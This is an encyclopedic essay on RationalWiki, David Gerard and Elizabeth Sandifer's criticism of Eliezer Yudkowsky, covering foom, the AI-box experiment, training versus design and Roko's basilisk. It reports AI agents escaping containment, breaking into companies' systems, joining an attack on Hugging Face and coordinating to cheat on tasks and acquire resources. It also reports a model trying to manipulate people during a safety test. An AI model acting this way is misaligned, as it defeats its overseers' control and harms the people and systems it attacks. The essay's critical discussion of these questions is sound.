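# RationalWiki, David Gerard and Elizabeth Sandifer's criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky

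## The critics, their subject and their writings

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning who has argued for more than twenty years that a machine far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. From about 2010, he and the community around him attracted critics from outside the AI laboratories, who published on blogs, in one crowdfunded book and on RationalWiki, a satirical sceptics' wiki. David Gerard, an Australian systems administrator living in London, was RationalWiki's most active writer on Yudkowsky. Elizabeth Sandifer, a critic and essayist, later extended the criticism to literature and politics in the crowdfunded book, *Neoreaction a Basilisk*.

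In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its first aim was to build a self-improving AI that would be friendly to people. Yudkowsky later came to think that a carelessly designed one would be lethal, and began arguing for caution. In 2006 he started writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog, alongside the economist Robin Hanson, and in February 2009 he moved his essays to his own forum, LessWrong. The essays, known as the Sequences, cover cognitive biases, probability and philosophy, and most of the forum's vocabulary comes from them. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through a Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010. The community around LessWrong and related blogs is known as the rationalists,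 and is unrelated to the philosophical school of that name.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, present the current version of the claim that the critics attack in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, a machine that surpasses humans at almost every mental task, everyone on Earth will die. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that its goals will almost certainly differ from the ones its makers wanted. They argue that a superintelligence could kill people without hating them, because it would have other uses for the matter and energy they depend on, and that it would win any contest.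 Its makers would get no second attempt, so Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the work worldwide. Most of the RationalWiki criticism predates the book and addresses an earlier version of the argument, in which a single AI quickly improves itself to overwhelming power.

### RationalWiki and the question of who wrote it

RationalWiki grew out of a dispute at Conservapedia, an encyclopedia that the activist Andrew Schlafly had set up as a conservative alternative to Wikipedia. In April 2007 Peter Lipson, a physician, tried to add evidence to Conservapedia's article on breast cancer against its claim that abortion was linked to the disease. The administrators questioned his credentials and blocked him. He and several other contributors left and started their own wiki, which opened that May. Its stated aims are to refute pseudoscience, document crank ideas and examine conspiracy theories,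 authoritarianism and fundamentalism. Volunteers write all of it as scientific sceptics, secularists and progressives, and do not aim for the neutral point of view that Wikipedia asks of its editors. Much of what they write is satire.

The RationalWiki article *LessWrong*, in a copy from March 2021, is a fair example of the critics' style. It sorts the forum's content under the headings "The good", "The meh" and "The bad". Under the first, it recommends particular essays and concedes that Yudkowsky's wish to live forever as a computer simulation does not spoil his explanation of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Under the last, it says: "The good bits are not original and the original bits are not good." A section that asks whether the community is a cult also praises its members for giving to charity and for changing their minds in response to good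 arguments. The sourcing is uneven. Many sentences have footnotes to LessWrong posts, but the accusation that forum members followed one critic around the internet to harass him has only a "citation needed" tag.

RationalWiki articles are unsigned, though the wiki software records which user made each revision. A page that has existed for a decade contains the work of many editors. A given sentence may be Gerard's own, one by another editor that he left in place, or one that someone added after he stopped editing the page.

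The fullest account of Gerard's share comes from a long profile of him that the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains posted to the Effective Altruism Forum. By that account, Gerard has made more than 30,000 edits to RationalWiki on all subjects, administers its servers and owns its Twitter account. He was the main editor of its LessWrong article during his early years on LessWrong. From 2013 he returned hundreds of times to the article on Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who did not help to create it, and in 2014 he took up the article on neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that began online. He also created the page on effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and career. These contributions are large, but only a page's edit history can show whether Gerard wrote a particular sentence. When two sympathisers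 tried to revise the effective altruism page, for example, Gerard undid the first attempt, but a different user undid the second, which was by the writer Kelsey Piper. His comments and blog posts are easier to attribute because he has nearly always signed them with his own name.

TracingWoodgrains calls himself a close onlooker with strong opinions, counts many rationalists as friends, and describes Gerard as a "malicious" critic. Gerard declined to be interviewed and suggested that TracingWoodgrains work from the public record. Most of what he reports about Gerard's years on LessWrong comes from dated comments and edits that others can check, and the few primary pages that cover the same events agree with him on the main points. He gets some details wrong, such as saying that Sandifer's book has six essays when it has seven. His account of Gerard's motives deserves less trust than the dates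 he gives.

### Gerard's years on LessWrong

Gerard was campaigning online before LessWrong existed. He ran a website against Scientology in the 1990s, became a Wikipedia administrator in 2004, and joined RationalWiki about a year after it was founded. When LessWrong appeared, he watched from a distance and, according to TracingWoodgrains, soon built a RationalWiki article about it. The early text had a "good" and a "bad". The good was that most of LessWrong's articles were "very interesting", Yudkowsky was smart and his work was thought-provoking; the bad was "the personality cult of Eliezer Yudkowsky". The headings of the 2021 article seem to derive from this division.

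Paul Crowley, a friend active in the rationalist community, urged Gerard to take part, and Gerard introduced himself on LessWrong in October 2010. "LessWrong irritating me seems good for me," he wrote. "Or productive, anyway." He posted more than three thousand comments over the next few years. He said he had expected the site to be weirder, and that he liked the number of very clever people there. He also acted as a sort of envoy between the two sites, describing LessWrong to RationalWiki's readers as the wiki's "teetotalling and disapproving older brother" and telling LessWrong's readers that RationalWiki cleaned up the toxic spills while they worked on raising the general level of sanity. All of this comes from comments that TracingWoodgrains collected.

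In May 2012, a user called LordSnow posted *RationalWiki's take on LW* (2012), and Gerard joined the discussion under his own name to defend the wiki. "It's really a skeptics' wiki," he wrote, and added that "there's not much cluefulness bar to being a skeptic". He explained that the founders had chosen the name RationalWiki because someone else already had skepticwiki.org. When another user called the site heavily ideological, Gerard asked for examples from articles that the wiki's own editors had rated bronze or silver, since he was ready to admit that a lot of the rest was worthless. He defended RationalWiki only modestly, as a hobbyists' project of very mixed quality in which somebody had put effort into a minority of the articles.

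Vladimir_M, the user he was answering, criticised the wiki more harshly, saying its writers assume that mainstream academia is correct, or, on openly political topics, that the respectable centre-left is, and that only crackpots or extremists could hold a serious contrarian view. He accepted that this assumption works well enough in physics, but said that where the institutions are biased, the wiki becomes "a passionate defender of all their biases and falsities". As his example he took the first suitable link on RationalWiki's main page, its article on pseudoscience, to avoid any suspicion of choosing a weak target. He complained that its writers treated peer review as essential to science, although journals adopted it widely only after the Second World War, and that they never considered whether pseudoscience might flourish inside a university.

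Some people in the LordSnow thread disagreed. JoshuaZ pointed out that some journals vetted papers long before the war and that RationalWiki's own page on peer review lists serious faults in the system. Bugmaster thought the writers at least wore "their biases on their sleeves" and did well when they kept to pseudoscience. Vladimir_M's two main replies to Gerard still got the highest scores on the page, 52 and 53. His opening comment scored 43, and nobody else's scored above 27. TracingWoodgrains calls his view the consensus on LessWrong. A few dozen votes in one thread are weak evidence of a consensus, but the view was clearly popular. It also bears on how to read RationalWiki on AI. Deferring to mainstream opinion can help a writer spot a crank, but the writer will be wrong about an unconventional claim exactly when the mainstream is, and so can't recognise someone who is right before the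 mainstream agrees. In 2012, most academics gave little thought to superintelligence.

Gerard was courteous throughout the exchange. He upvoted one critic and thanked him for a link to an essay by "Mencius Moldbug", the pen name of the neoreactionary blogger Curtis Yarvin, then criticized the essay's reasoning in detail. He also had a workable relationship with Yudkowsky. TracingWoodgrains reports that in 2013 Yudkowsky gave detailed advice on RationalWiki's cold fusion article, remarking that "the right to mock has to be earned, not stolen", and said Gerard was critical but not a troll.

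By the summer of 2013 Gerard was complaining on the forum about "the racists, sexists and Libertarians" there, and by early 2014 he found much of it "utterly offputting and repellent". He stopped being a regular that year. In August 2014, in an argument over the basilisk, Yudkowsky accused him of a pattern of malicious lying and asked readers not to take Gerard's word for things.

TracingWoodgrains attributes the turn to disillusionment with the internet at large. He emphasizes a dispute in August 2013 over the title of Wikipedia's article on Chelsea Manning, after which the site's arbitration committee admonished Gerard and banned his friend Sandifer. That may be part of it, but Gerard had disliked LessWrong's occasional discussions of race and IQ from early on, and stopped going to meetups after someone raised the subject at one. He was also complaining about racists on the forum a couple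 of weeks before the Manning dispute. Gerard could have become just as hostile from repeatedly encountering those views, even without any grievance against Wikipedia.

### Sandifer and the versions of the book

Sandifer first became known as a television critic. Her blog project TARDIS Eruditorum went through every *Doctor Who* story in order and used the programme to tell a history of British culture since 1963. In 2015 she wrote a widely read essay against the far-right campaign to capture the Hugo Awards for science fiction, and she later debated one of its leaders, Vox Day. She has a doctorate, and her academic training and interest in William Blake both show in the book.

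Sandifer and Gerard had been friends for over a decade, "starting in the Wikipedia trenches", as she put it in *Saturday Waffling (April 23rd, 2016)*, a post on her site Eruditorum Press. The book then ran to about fifty thousand words, which she had sent him in instalments of two thousand as she wrote, according to the notes to a podcast that Eruditorum Press released in May 2016, where she calls him the volunteer copyeditor. Gerard (2016) described a larger role in *“Neoreaction a Basilisk” … is kickstarting*, writing that he had begged for a preview and then spent six months "researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity". The book and the RationalWiki articles are therefore not independent verdicts on Yudkowsky, since Gerard worked on both and Sandifer cites the wiki's basilisk article in her text. On the last day of the fundraising campaign, *The Last Neoreaction a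 Basilisk Post You'll Have To Read* directed backers to a "not-review" by Andrew Hickey, and RationalWiki later put a quotation from that piece at the head of its article on LessWrong.

Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2016) exists in more than one form, and people who quote it do not always say which they mean. Its campaign on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter opened around 1 May 2016, raising about $3,000 in the first eighteen hours and more than $13,000 by the final day. Sandifer promised further essays as the total rose, including one on Gamergate, the 2014 online campaign against women in video games, and one on Donald Trump. Goodreads, a site for readers' reviews, gives 24 June 2016 as the book's first publication date, and reviews of the title essay appeared there in August. The essay discusses Yudkowsky, Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land together.

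The full edition followed in 2017. Eruditorum Press's launch announcement, *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2017), describes seven essays "about the alt-right and the end of the world". In December 2017 a Goodreads reviewer who had read the Kickstarter version noted that the new one had more content and further edits. Open Library lists Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2017) at 354 pages, with a second author, Jack Graham, who co-wrote the essay on the Austrian School of economics. Yudkowsky is a main subject of the title essay only. The other six deal with Gamergate, Trump, libertarian economists, lizard-people conspiracy theories, feminists who reject transgender women, and the investor Peter Thiel.

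Sandifer has published her essays on Eruditorum Press. Gerard later wrote two books against cryptocurrency, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017) and *Libra Shrugged* (2020), and in 2024 he and the journalist Amy Castor started Pivot to AI, a news site hostile to the AI industry. He resigned as a Wikipedia administrator in July 2025, after other editors opened a petition for his recall.

In April 2025 a group of people RationalWiki had written about sued its parent foundation for defamation, and there was talk that the foundation might dissolve. The foundation settled out of court within the month and agreed to delete the articles about the plaintiffs. The wiki is still running. In March 2026 it had more than 8,000 articles and 314 active users (accounts that had taken at least one action on the site in a month).

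## RationalWiki's charges against Yudkowsky's AI claims and his authority

RationalWiki's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* contains the wiki's fullest case against him. A copy from March 2021, some twenty months before ChatGPT came out, puts the word "research" in quotation marks in the heading of its AI section, then turns to his education, his publications and the projects he never finished. The article mixes technical objections with personal ones. For example, a point about ethics and computers ends in a gibe about how clever he thinks he is. Some of the technical objections have held up much better than others.

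### Glacial progress and the AI in the box

RationalWiki's editors described Yudkowsky as believing that the singularity, the point at which self-improving machines surpass human abilities, would come soon "despite glacial progress in AI so far". They were just as unimpressed by AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky had said beforehand that such a win would mean the singularity was getting closer. The editors answered that computers had already beaten the best players at checkers and chess and were still far less intelligent than a human infant. That was a fair point about chess, where the winning programs mostly searched through moves using rules that experts had tuned. AlphaGo, however, learned to play with neural networks, and researchers later applied the same general approach to language and computer code.

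By 2026 the word "glacial" was indefensible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list what had happened since the book came out. Coding agents had learned to do software tasks that take a programmer hours. By March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, whose hacking ability they compare to a nation state's. In July agents at OpenAI began breaking into other companies' systems. They want readers to be alarmed, but they are not the only source for these events. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

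Yudkowsky gets less credit for this than he might, because he had been saying "soon" since the 1990s. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalls his claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives him more credit. Around 2008, Aaronson agreed with most of his colleagues that the worry was comically premature. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the book, he admits that he had not seen as far ahead as Yudkowsky and Soares.

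The editors also complained about the AI-box experiment, in which Yudkowsky wanted to show that people could not keep a very clever AI locked up because it would talk its way out. He played the AI, another person played the jailer, and he reported success but never published the transcripts. The editors were right to complain, because a result that nobody can examine is very weak evidence.

The events of 2026 support part of the claim behind the experiment. According to Yudkowsky and his co-authors, agents inside OpenAI got loose in May and quickly reached the internet, so containment did fail. But the agents escaped by technical means and didn't need to persuade a guard. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model did try to manipulate people outside, though the testers had left its internet access on. Neither case shows whether an AI could persuade someone determined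 to keep it contained.

### Designed minds and trained ones

RationalWiki's best technical objection is to Yudkowsky's idea of how a general AI would work. The editors wrote that he expected it to run on Bayesian logic or some form of decision theory, a formal rule for choosing actions. They pointed out that no real computer could carry out the calculations in his examples. They said that actual AI research tries to reproduce natural intelligence "in all its messy glory" and relies on learning.

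RationalWiki's editors cited a dialogue between Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, and the AI researcher Pei Wang. The dialogue is weak support for a claim about mainstream AI, since Wang was working on his own unusual logic-based system. Yudkowsky's writing provides better evidence. A reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI quotes him in 2008 on a "Bayesian superintelligence" that would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis after three frames of video of a falling apple. He was describing how much an ideal reasoner could extract from very little data, not proposing a design. Still, his institute treated this ideal as a useful guide to real AI, and by 2010 its main research subject was decision theory. The systems that now write code and break into companies are neural networks that learned from examples. The editors were right on this point, and Yudkowsky's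 institute had chosen the wrong subject.

The objection doesn't apply to the 2025 book, which is about AI that developers train. But Yudkowsky had worked out much of his analysis for a machine that people design, and it isn't obvious how much of it applies to a trained one. In the older argument, programmers write down a goal but leave out something that matters, and the machine does exactly what they wrote. The newer argument is about a machine that is never given a written goal and ends up with whatever aims happened to produce good behaviour in training.

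Some of the old reasoning applies both to machines that maximise a written formula and to trained networks. Intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, and a machine can pursue almost any goal better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Other parts of the reasoning need new support for trained networks. A machine built to maximise a formula has one consistent goal and a reason to protect it. A trained network might instead have a mix of habits, and only experiments can show whether further training will combine them into a single goal. A network trained on an enormous amount of human writing also starts out closer to human concerns than an equation does.

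RationalWiki's editors said there was no reason for an AI made of "totally abstract mathematical functions" to share human values, which hinted that an AI modelled on people might share them. The OpenAI agents count against the optimistic version of that idea, since they had learned from human writing and still coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. That behaviour is far short of a stable wish to take over the world, however. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, finds the book more up to date than Yudkowsky's earlier work but "significantly less coherent", with premises that he and Soares don't fully explain. That could easily happen when an author moves an argument from one kind of machine to another. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also treats the case as open.

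### The morality module and minimax

RationalWiki's editors accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by fearing an AI that could rewrite its own code while wanting to add a "morality module" that would somehow be immune from alteration. This misreads him. Yudkowsky hoped the AI would be able to change its values but would choose not to. Similarly, a person who loves their children would refuse a pill that made them stop caring, even if it were easy to swallow, because they still care when they make the choice. LessWrong's profile of him, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists his main interest as a theory of agents that "retain stable preferences while rewriting their source code". So he had seen the difficulty and made it his research problem. The editors could have pointed out that he has not solved it. They do mention, in brackets, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that an AI might sometimes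 have reasons to change its final goals.

The editors made a stronger case against his plan for what the AI's values should be. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, and act on that. The proposal was meant to spare programmers from having to settle ethics by leaving the question to improved versions of everyone, but the editors mocked him for expecting to settle it after thousands of years of philosophy. They did find a large gap, though. Yudkowsky wrote only that the AI would do "something complicated" at the crucial step, where it gets from a person's brain to that person's considered wishes.

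RationalWiki's editors sometimes understood AI poorly themselves. The article *Roko's basilisk* objects to Yudkowsky's habit of adding up benefits and harms across many people, and states that real-world AI development "tends to use minimax". Minimax means choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. It comes from games such as chess, where a player assumes the opponent will find the most damaging reply.

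Developers of modern AI mostly adjust a network to reduce its average error over all its training examples, or to increase the reward it can expect on average. Suppose one version of a network makes errors of 1, 1 and 10 on three examples and another makes errors of 4, 4 and 5. The averages are 4 and about 4.3, so the first version is better by the standard of ordinary training. Minimax compares only the worst errors, 10 and 5, so by that standard the second is better. Some methods use minimax, including ones that train a network against an adversary, but they are exceptions. Averaging rewards is closer to the arithmetic that the editors were criticising than to their alternative, but a training rule is not an ethical theory, so the comparison does little to support either side.

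### Hanson's objection to foom

The editors rely on Robin Hanson's arguments against foom, the nickname for a single AI's sudden leap to overwhelming power. Hanson debated Yudkowsky in a series of posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky's institute later published both sides as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson accepted that machines would eventually do almost every mental task better than people, but he found it "implausibly extreme" that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go, within weeks, from losing to one ordinary human to defeating everyone.

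Yudkowsky gave his fuller answer in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he says the key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much extra intelligence an AI gets from using its intelligence to improve itself. As a toy example, suppose each improvement lets the AI find another one k times as large. If k is one half, the improvements add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* mentions a reason to doubt that k stays high, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook: some problems may be so hard to compute that greater intelligence soon stops helping.

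Hanson's objection holds even if k is large, because discoveries can spread, and then the whole economy speeds up together and no single machine gets far ahead. In 2016 he compared general-purpose AI to nation states, which depend on many workers and a constant exchange of ideas. Yudkowsky replied that AI laboratories exchanged almost no trained components. The RationalWiki editors tried to refute him with an article about TensorFlow, but TensorFlow is a set of programming tools, so it doesn't bear on whether companies share the networks they have trained. Later developments are better evidence against his reply. Companies now routinely download and build on each other's trained models through sites such as Hugging Face. Several firms have also stayed close together for years while spending heavily, and none has left the others behind in a matter of weeks.

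That favours Hanson so far, though machines have not yet taken over AI research entirely, which is when Yudkowsky expected the explosion. When Hanson offered a way to test his theory, Yudkowsky said that the world would already have "ended" before anyone could check. The RationalWiki editors reported this reply with an exclamation mark, and other critics have since argued at length that such claims can't be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that there is no standard argument for them to respond to. They first published the paper on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, so they have a business to defend, but a theory that can only be checked after everyone is dead does need some predictions that can be checked earlier. The book itself depends less on foom, because if nobody can control what a superintelligence wants, it makes little difference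 whether one company builds it in a week or five companies build it in ten years.

### Degrees, papers and unfinished projects

Yudkowsky, who calls himself an autodidact, did not finish high school and has no degree. RationalWiki's editors add that he has "pretty much no accomplishments of any sort" beyond getting money from the investor Peter Thiel. They say he is almost entirely unpublished outside his own institute and blogs, and that as of 2015 his papers had two citations in the academic journals archived on JSTOR.

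The publication charge is exaggerated. JSTOR is a poor place to look for citations to work on AI, because it is strongest in the humanities and social sciences and computer scientists publish largely in conference proceedings. The editors concede in a footnote that he has one conference paper, from 2011. He also wrote two chapters, one of them on cognitive biases and global risks, for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). Bostrom, a friend, co-edited that volume and later wrote a chapter with him for a Cambridge handbook. This is still a short and rather clubby list for someone who makes such large claims. The 2025 book became a bestseller, but it doesn't strengthen his academic record, because Little, Brown is a trade publisher and doesn't do peer review.

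RationalWiki's editors claim that Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, produced fewer papers in a decade and a half than one physics student does during a doctorate. Their count seems careless, since their own article describes a stream of reports and joint papers from 2001 onwards, and *LessWrong*'s editors credit MIRI with three journal articles in 2012 alone. *LessWrong*'s editors make a better point when they say that MIRI published nothing in a peer-reviewed journal before 2012.

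RationalWiki's list of Yudkowsky's abandoned projects is accurate. Work on Flare, a programming language for building a superhuman AI, began in 2000 and stopped in 2003 before the language was finished. Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky proposed in March 2015 as a possible successor to Wikipedia, Tumblr or peer review, cost about $300,000 and changed direction several times before its developers gave up two years later. One of them wrote that Yudkowsky often overruled the team, was frequently unavailable, and was the only person seriously using the product. Yudkowsky had warned at the start that his projects turned out extremely well no more than a third of the time. He did finish his long Harry Potter novel, which RationalWiki's editors count in his favour.

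The critics were badly wrong about Yudkowsky's influence. *The end is nigh* (Ball, 2025), a scathing review in the Spectator, credits him with helping to introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder, and notes that Sam Altman called him critical in the decision to start OpenAI. By Yudkowsky's own standards, these may be the worst things he ever did. Hostile reviewers now accept that he is influential. *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) describes him as a key figure behind the ideas of the AI industry and objects that he got there "through blogging and fanfiction".

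### GiveWell's judgement

RationalWiki's editors relied on the most careful criticism of Yudkowsky's institute, which came from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, published it on LessWrong in 2012. According to the editors' summary, he found the institute's arguments poorly made and too dependent on tiny chances of enormous outcomes, and thought its staff had no good reason to believe they were unusually rational. He also said that active AI researchers did not endorse the institute's claims and that it avoided testing them. The editors report his conclusion that donations would work against the institute's own goals, "approximately the worst thing you could say about a charity".

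They left out the institute's response. Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about "past organizational competence", or mistaken but not yet clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, counted this admission strongly in the institute's favour. One disputed point was his suggestion that developers could build AI as a tool that works out options and shows them to a person but doesn't act by itself. Developers could have stopped at such tools, but companies have since put great effort into agents that act.

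The editors do mention that Karnofsky "walked back" his opinion. In 2016 he wrote that he had come to take the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. Open Philanthropy, the funder he then helped to run, gave MIRI $500,000 that year while stating strong reservations about its technical research. He had changed his mind about the danger far more than about the quality of MIRI's work, a distinction that "walked back" omits. Yudkowsky himself became pessimistic about the prospects of such work. Kraus recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because humanity was not going to solve the problem. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone speaking for the institute told a questioner that its past was a poor guide to its plans because it meant to try things unlike anything it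 had done before.

All this is a good reason not to take Yudkowsky's word for anything. It should lower a reader's confidence in the secret AI-box results, in his sense of timing, and in his near-certainty that everyone will die, which depends heavily on personal judgement. A donor in 2012 would have been right to care about it. But Hanson could dispute foom without considering Yudkowsky's education, and the claim that training doesn't let engineers choose an AI's goals is true or false whoever makes it. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, says that the only question that matters is whether the book is correct. That's too strong for readers who can't check the technical steps and have to decide whom to believe.

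Such readers can now consult other people. RationalWiki's basilisk article opens with a quotation from the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that people who actually work on AI regard the scaremongering as lunacy. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed within hours and put the odds of AI killing everyone within a decade above one in ten. His estimate is far from Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but even further from dismissing the danger as lunacy.

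### The cult charge and the essays of 2026

Duncan, a software engineer, doubts that the people warning about AI reached their views independently, because the loudest warnings come from one subculture whose members staff the laboratories and the safety institutes. This objection is a more serious version of the old joke that LessWrong was a cult.

RationalWiki's editors never fully committed to the joke that the forum was a cult. By 2021 they thought that "the appearance of a cult has faded", leaving a like-minded crowd with a narrow membership, and they softened even this by praising its members' generosity and open-mindedness. They note that some users, annoyed that search engines linked the site with the word "cult", began writing "phyg", which is "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet. They also report that the most popular post in the forum's history was Karnofsky's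 attack on Yudkowsky's institute, which members of a personality cult would be unlikely to vote for.

RationalWiki's complaint about jargon is mostly fair. Philosophers have long called the view that free will can coexist with determinism "compatibilism", but on LessWrong it became "requiredism". Renaming an old idea makes it harder for newcomers to find what others have already said about it. The editors did call some coinages useful, such as the "ugh field", the instinctive distaste people feel for a difficult decision.

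The charge has become more serious since then because of the Zizians, a small splinter group whose members Duncan links to six deaths. Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, reports that most rationalists are appalled by them, but that Ozy Brennan, a writer within the community, does not think their case is a complete anomaly. Brennan's observation is troubling, but it concerns small groups on the edges of the community more than the thousands of people who read a website.

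Duncan prefers to speak of a religion. He opens with a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, where the organiser told nearly five hundred people, some of them employees of AI organisations, that he didn't think they were going to make it. His chapter titles include "The prophet" and "Yudkowsky's Apostles". RationalWiki had made the same comparison years earlier, advising readers of its basilisk article to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God". Duncan acknowledges that these people form a social scene and are "not a secret society coordinating over dinner".

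Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares America's handling of AI to a world where the authorities ignore drones falling on people's heads and pay bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into humans. Greenwood wants more attention for lost jobs, scams and violence that chatbots inspire. RationalWiki's editors had also said that some critics saw more urgent threats than an unfriendly AI, including coding errors and deliberate weaponisation.

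Duncan and Greenwood seem to have drawn little directly on the older critics. Duncan's opening chapter doesn't mention RationalWiki, Gerard or Sandifer, and Greenwood's mention of the basilisk links to Wikipedia. By 2026 newspapers had covered the Harry Potter novel, the group houses and the basilisk, so a hostile essayist could find them there.

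## The dispute over Roko's basilisk

The basilisk is the best-known story about LessWrong, and RationalWiki's editors did much to spread it. On 23 July 2010, a prolific member called Roko, then an intern at Yudkowsky's institute, posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He argued that a benevolent superintelligence might torture people who had known it was possible but had not given enough money to bring it about. The idea got its name after another user compared it to the "basilisk" in a David Langford story, an image that harms anyone who looks at it.

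### Roko's argument

The AI in Roko's argument is the one Yudkowsky hoped to build, guided by humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). About 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI could save many of them. It would therefore prefer to have existed sooner, and larger donations to the research might have made that happen.

But by the time the AI exists, the donors have already given or not given. Roko needed further premises for the AI's threat to influence that earlier choice. The AI must be able to reconstruct people from the past accurately enough to predict their choices, and then punish the reconstructions. Those people must also care what happens to their reconstructions. Yudkowsky had argued that a mind is a pattern of information and that an exact copy of you is you, not merely a twin, which gives anyone who believes this a reason to fear the copy's pain.

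The last premises come from decision theory and are usually introduced with Newcomb's problem. A predictor offers a player two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory, which considers only an act's effects, recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the first box adds $1,000 either way. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the second box average $990,000 and players who take both average $11,000. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) recommends taking only the second box. Under TDT, an agent chooses as if fixing the output of every copy or prediction of its own reasoning, including the prediction that filled the box.

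Two agents who reason like this, and who know each other well enough, could cooperate without ever communicating, which LessWrong's members call acausal trade. Roko saw that agents could also make threats this way. Suppose Alice lives now and Bob is an AI that will exist in a century. Alice knows Bob's whole program, and can see that he will torture a copy of her unless she leaves him money. She has a reason to pay although Bob does not exist yet. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he wouldn't punish her, since that couldn't change whether she had paid, and Alice could predict this. If he followed TDT, he might punish her, because her prediction depends on what he would do.

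Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than all their disposable income. People who were ignoring the problem would live in a world of fun and plenty, while the less generous half of those trying to solve it might be in hell. He suggested escaping punishment by buying a lottery ticket after firmly resolving to donate any winnings. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer wins and donates the money.

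When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates rather than more donations, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. He wanted the institute to replace CEV with a design that could not threaten the people trying to help.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He wrote in capitals that people must not think about superintelligences blackmailing them in enough detail to give the superintelligences a motive to follow through. He wrote that the obvious policy was to accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking about such blackmail in that much detail knew the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure he knew it himself.

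Within four hours Yudkowsky had deleted the post and the whole discussion. His notice stated that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He hoped that everything in it was false, but considered the harm reason enough to remove it even so. LessWrong's moderators kept the subject banned until October 2015 and removed later comments that mentioned it. Roko deleted his own posts and left, then returned some months later to say that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers every time a post was deleted, hoping to provoke harmful regulation that would make a catastrophe very slightly more likely. Yudkowsky did not give in, which was consistent with his advice about blackmail.

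The ban made the idea famous. In November 2014 the webcomic xkcd joked about it, and LessWrong's members discussed the damage in a thread called *Todays xkcd*. One member estimated that a hundred more people had heard of the basilisk because of Yudkowsky's reaction. Another proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. Yudkowsky wrote that he had left the thread up because he felt "too lethargic to delete it".

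### What RationalWiki got right

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong about an idea so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it. "Yes they really do believe that," the editor wrote. By 2021 the wiki's editors had dropped that claim. The wiki's article *Roko's basilisk* states that neither Yudkowsky nor LessWrong advocates the basilisk as true, but that "they do advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it".

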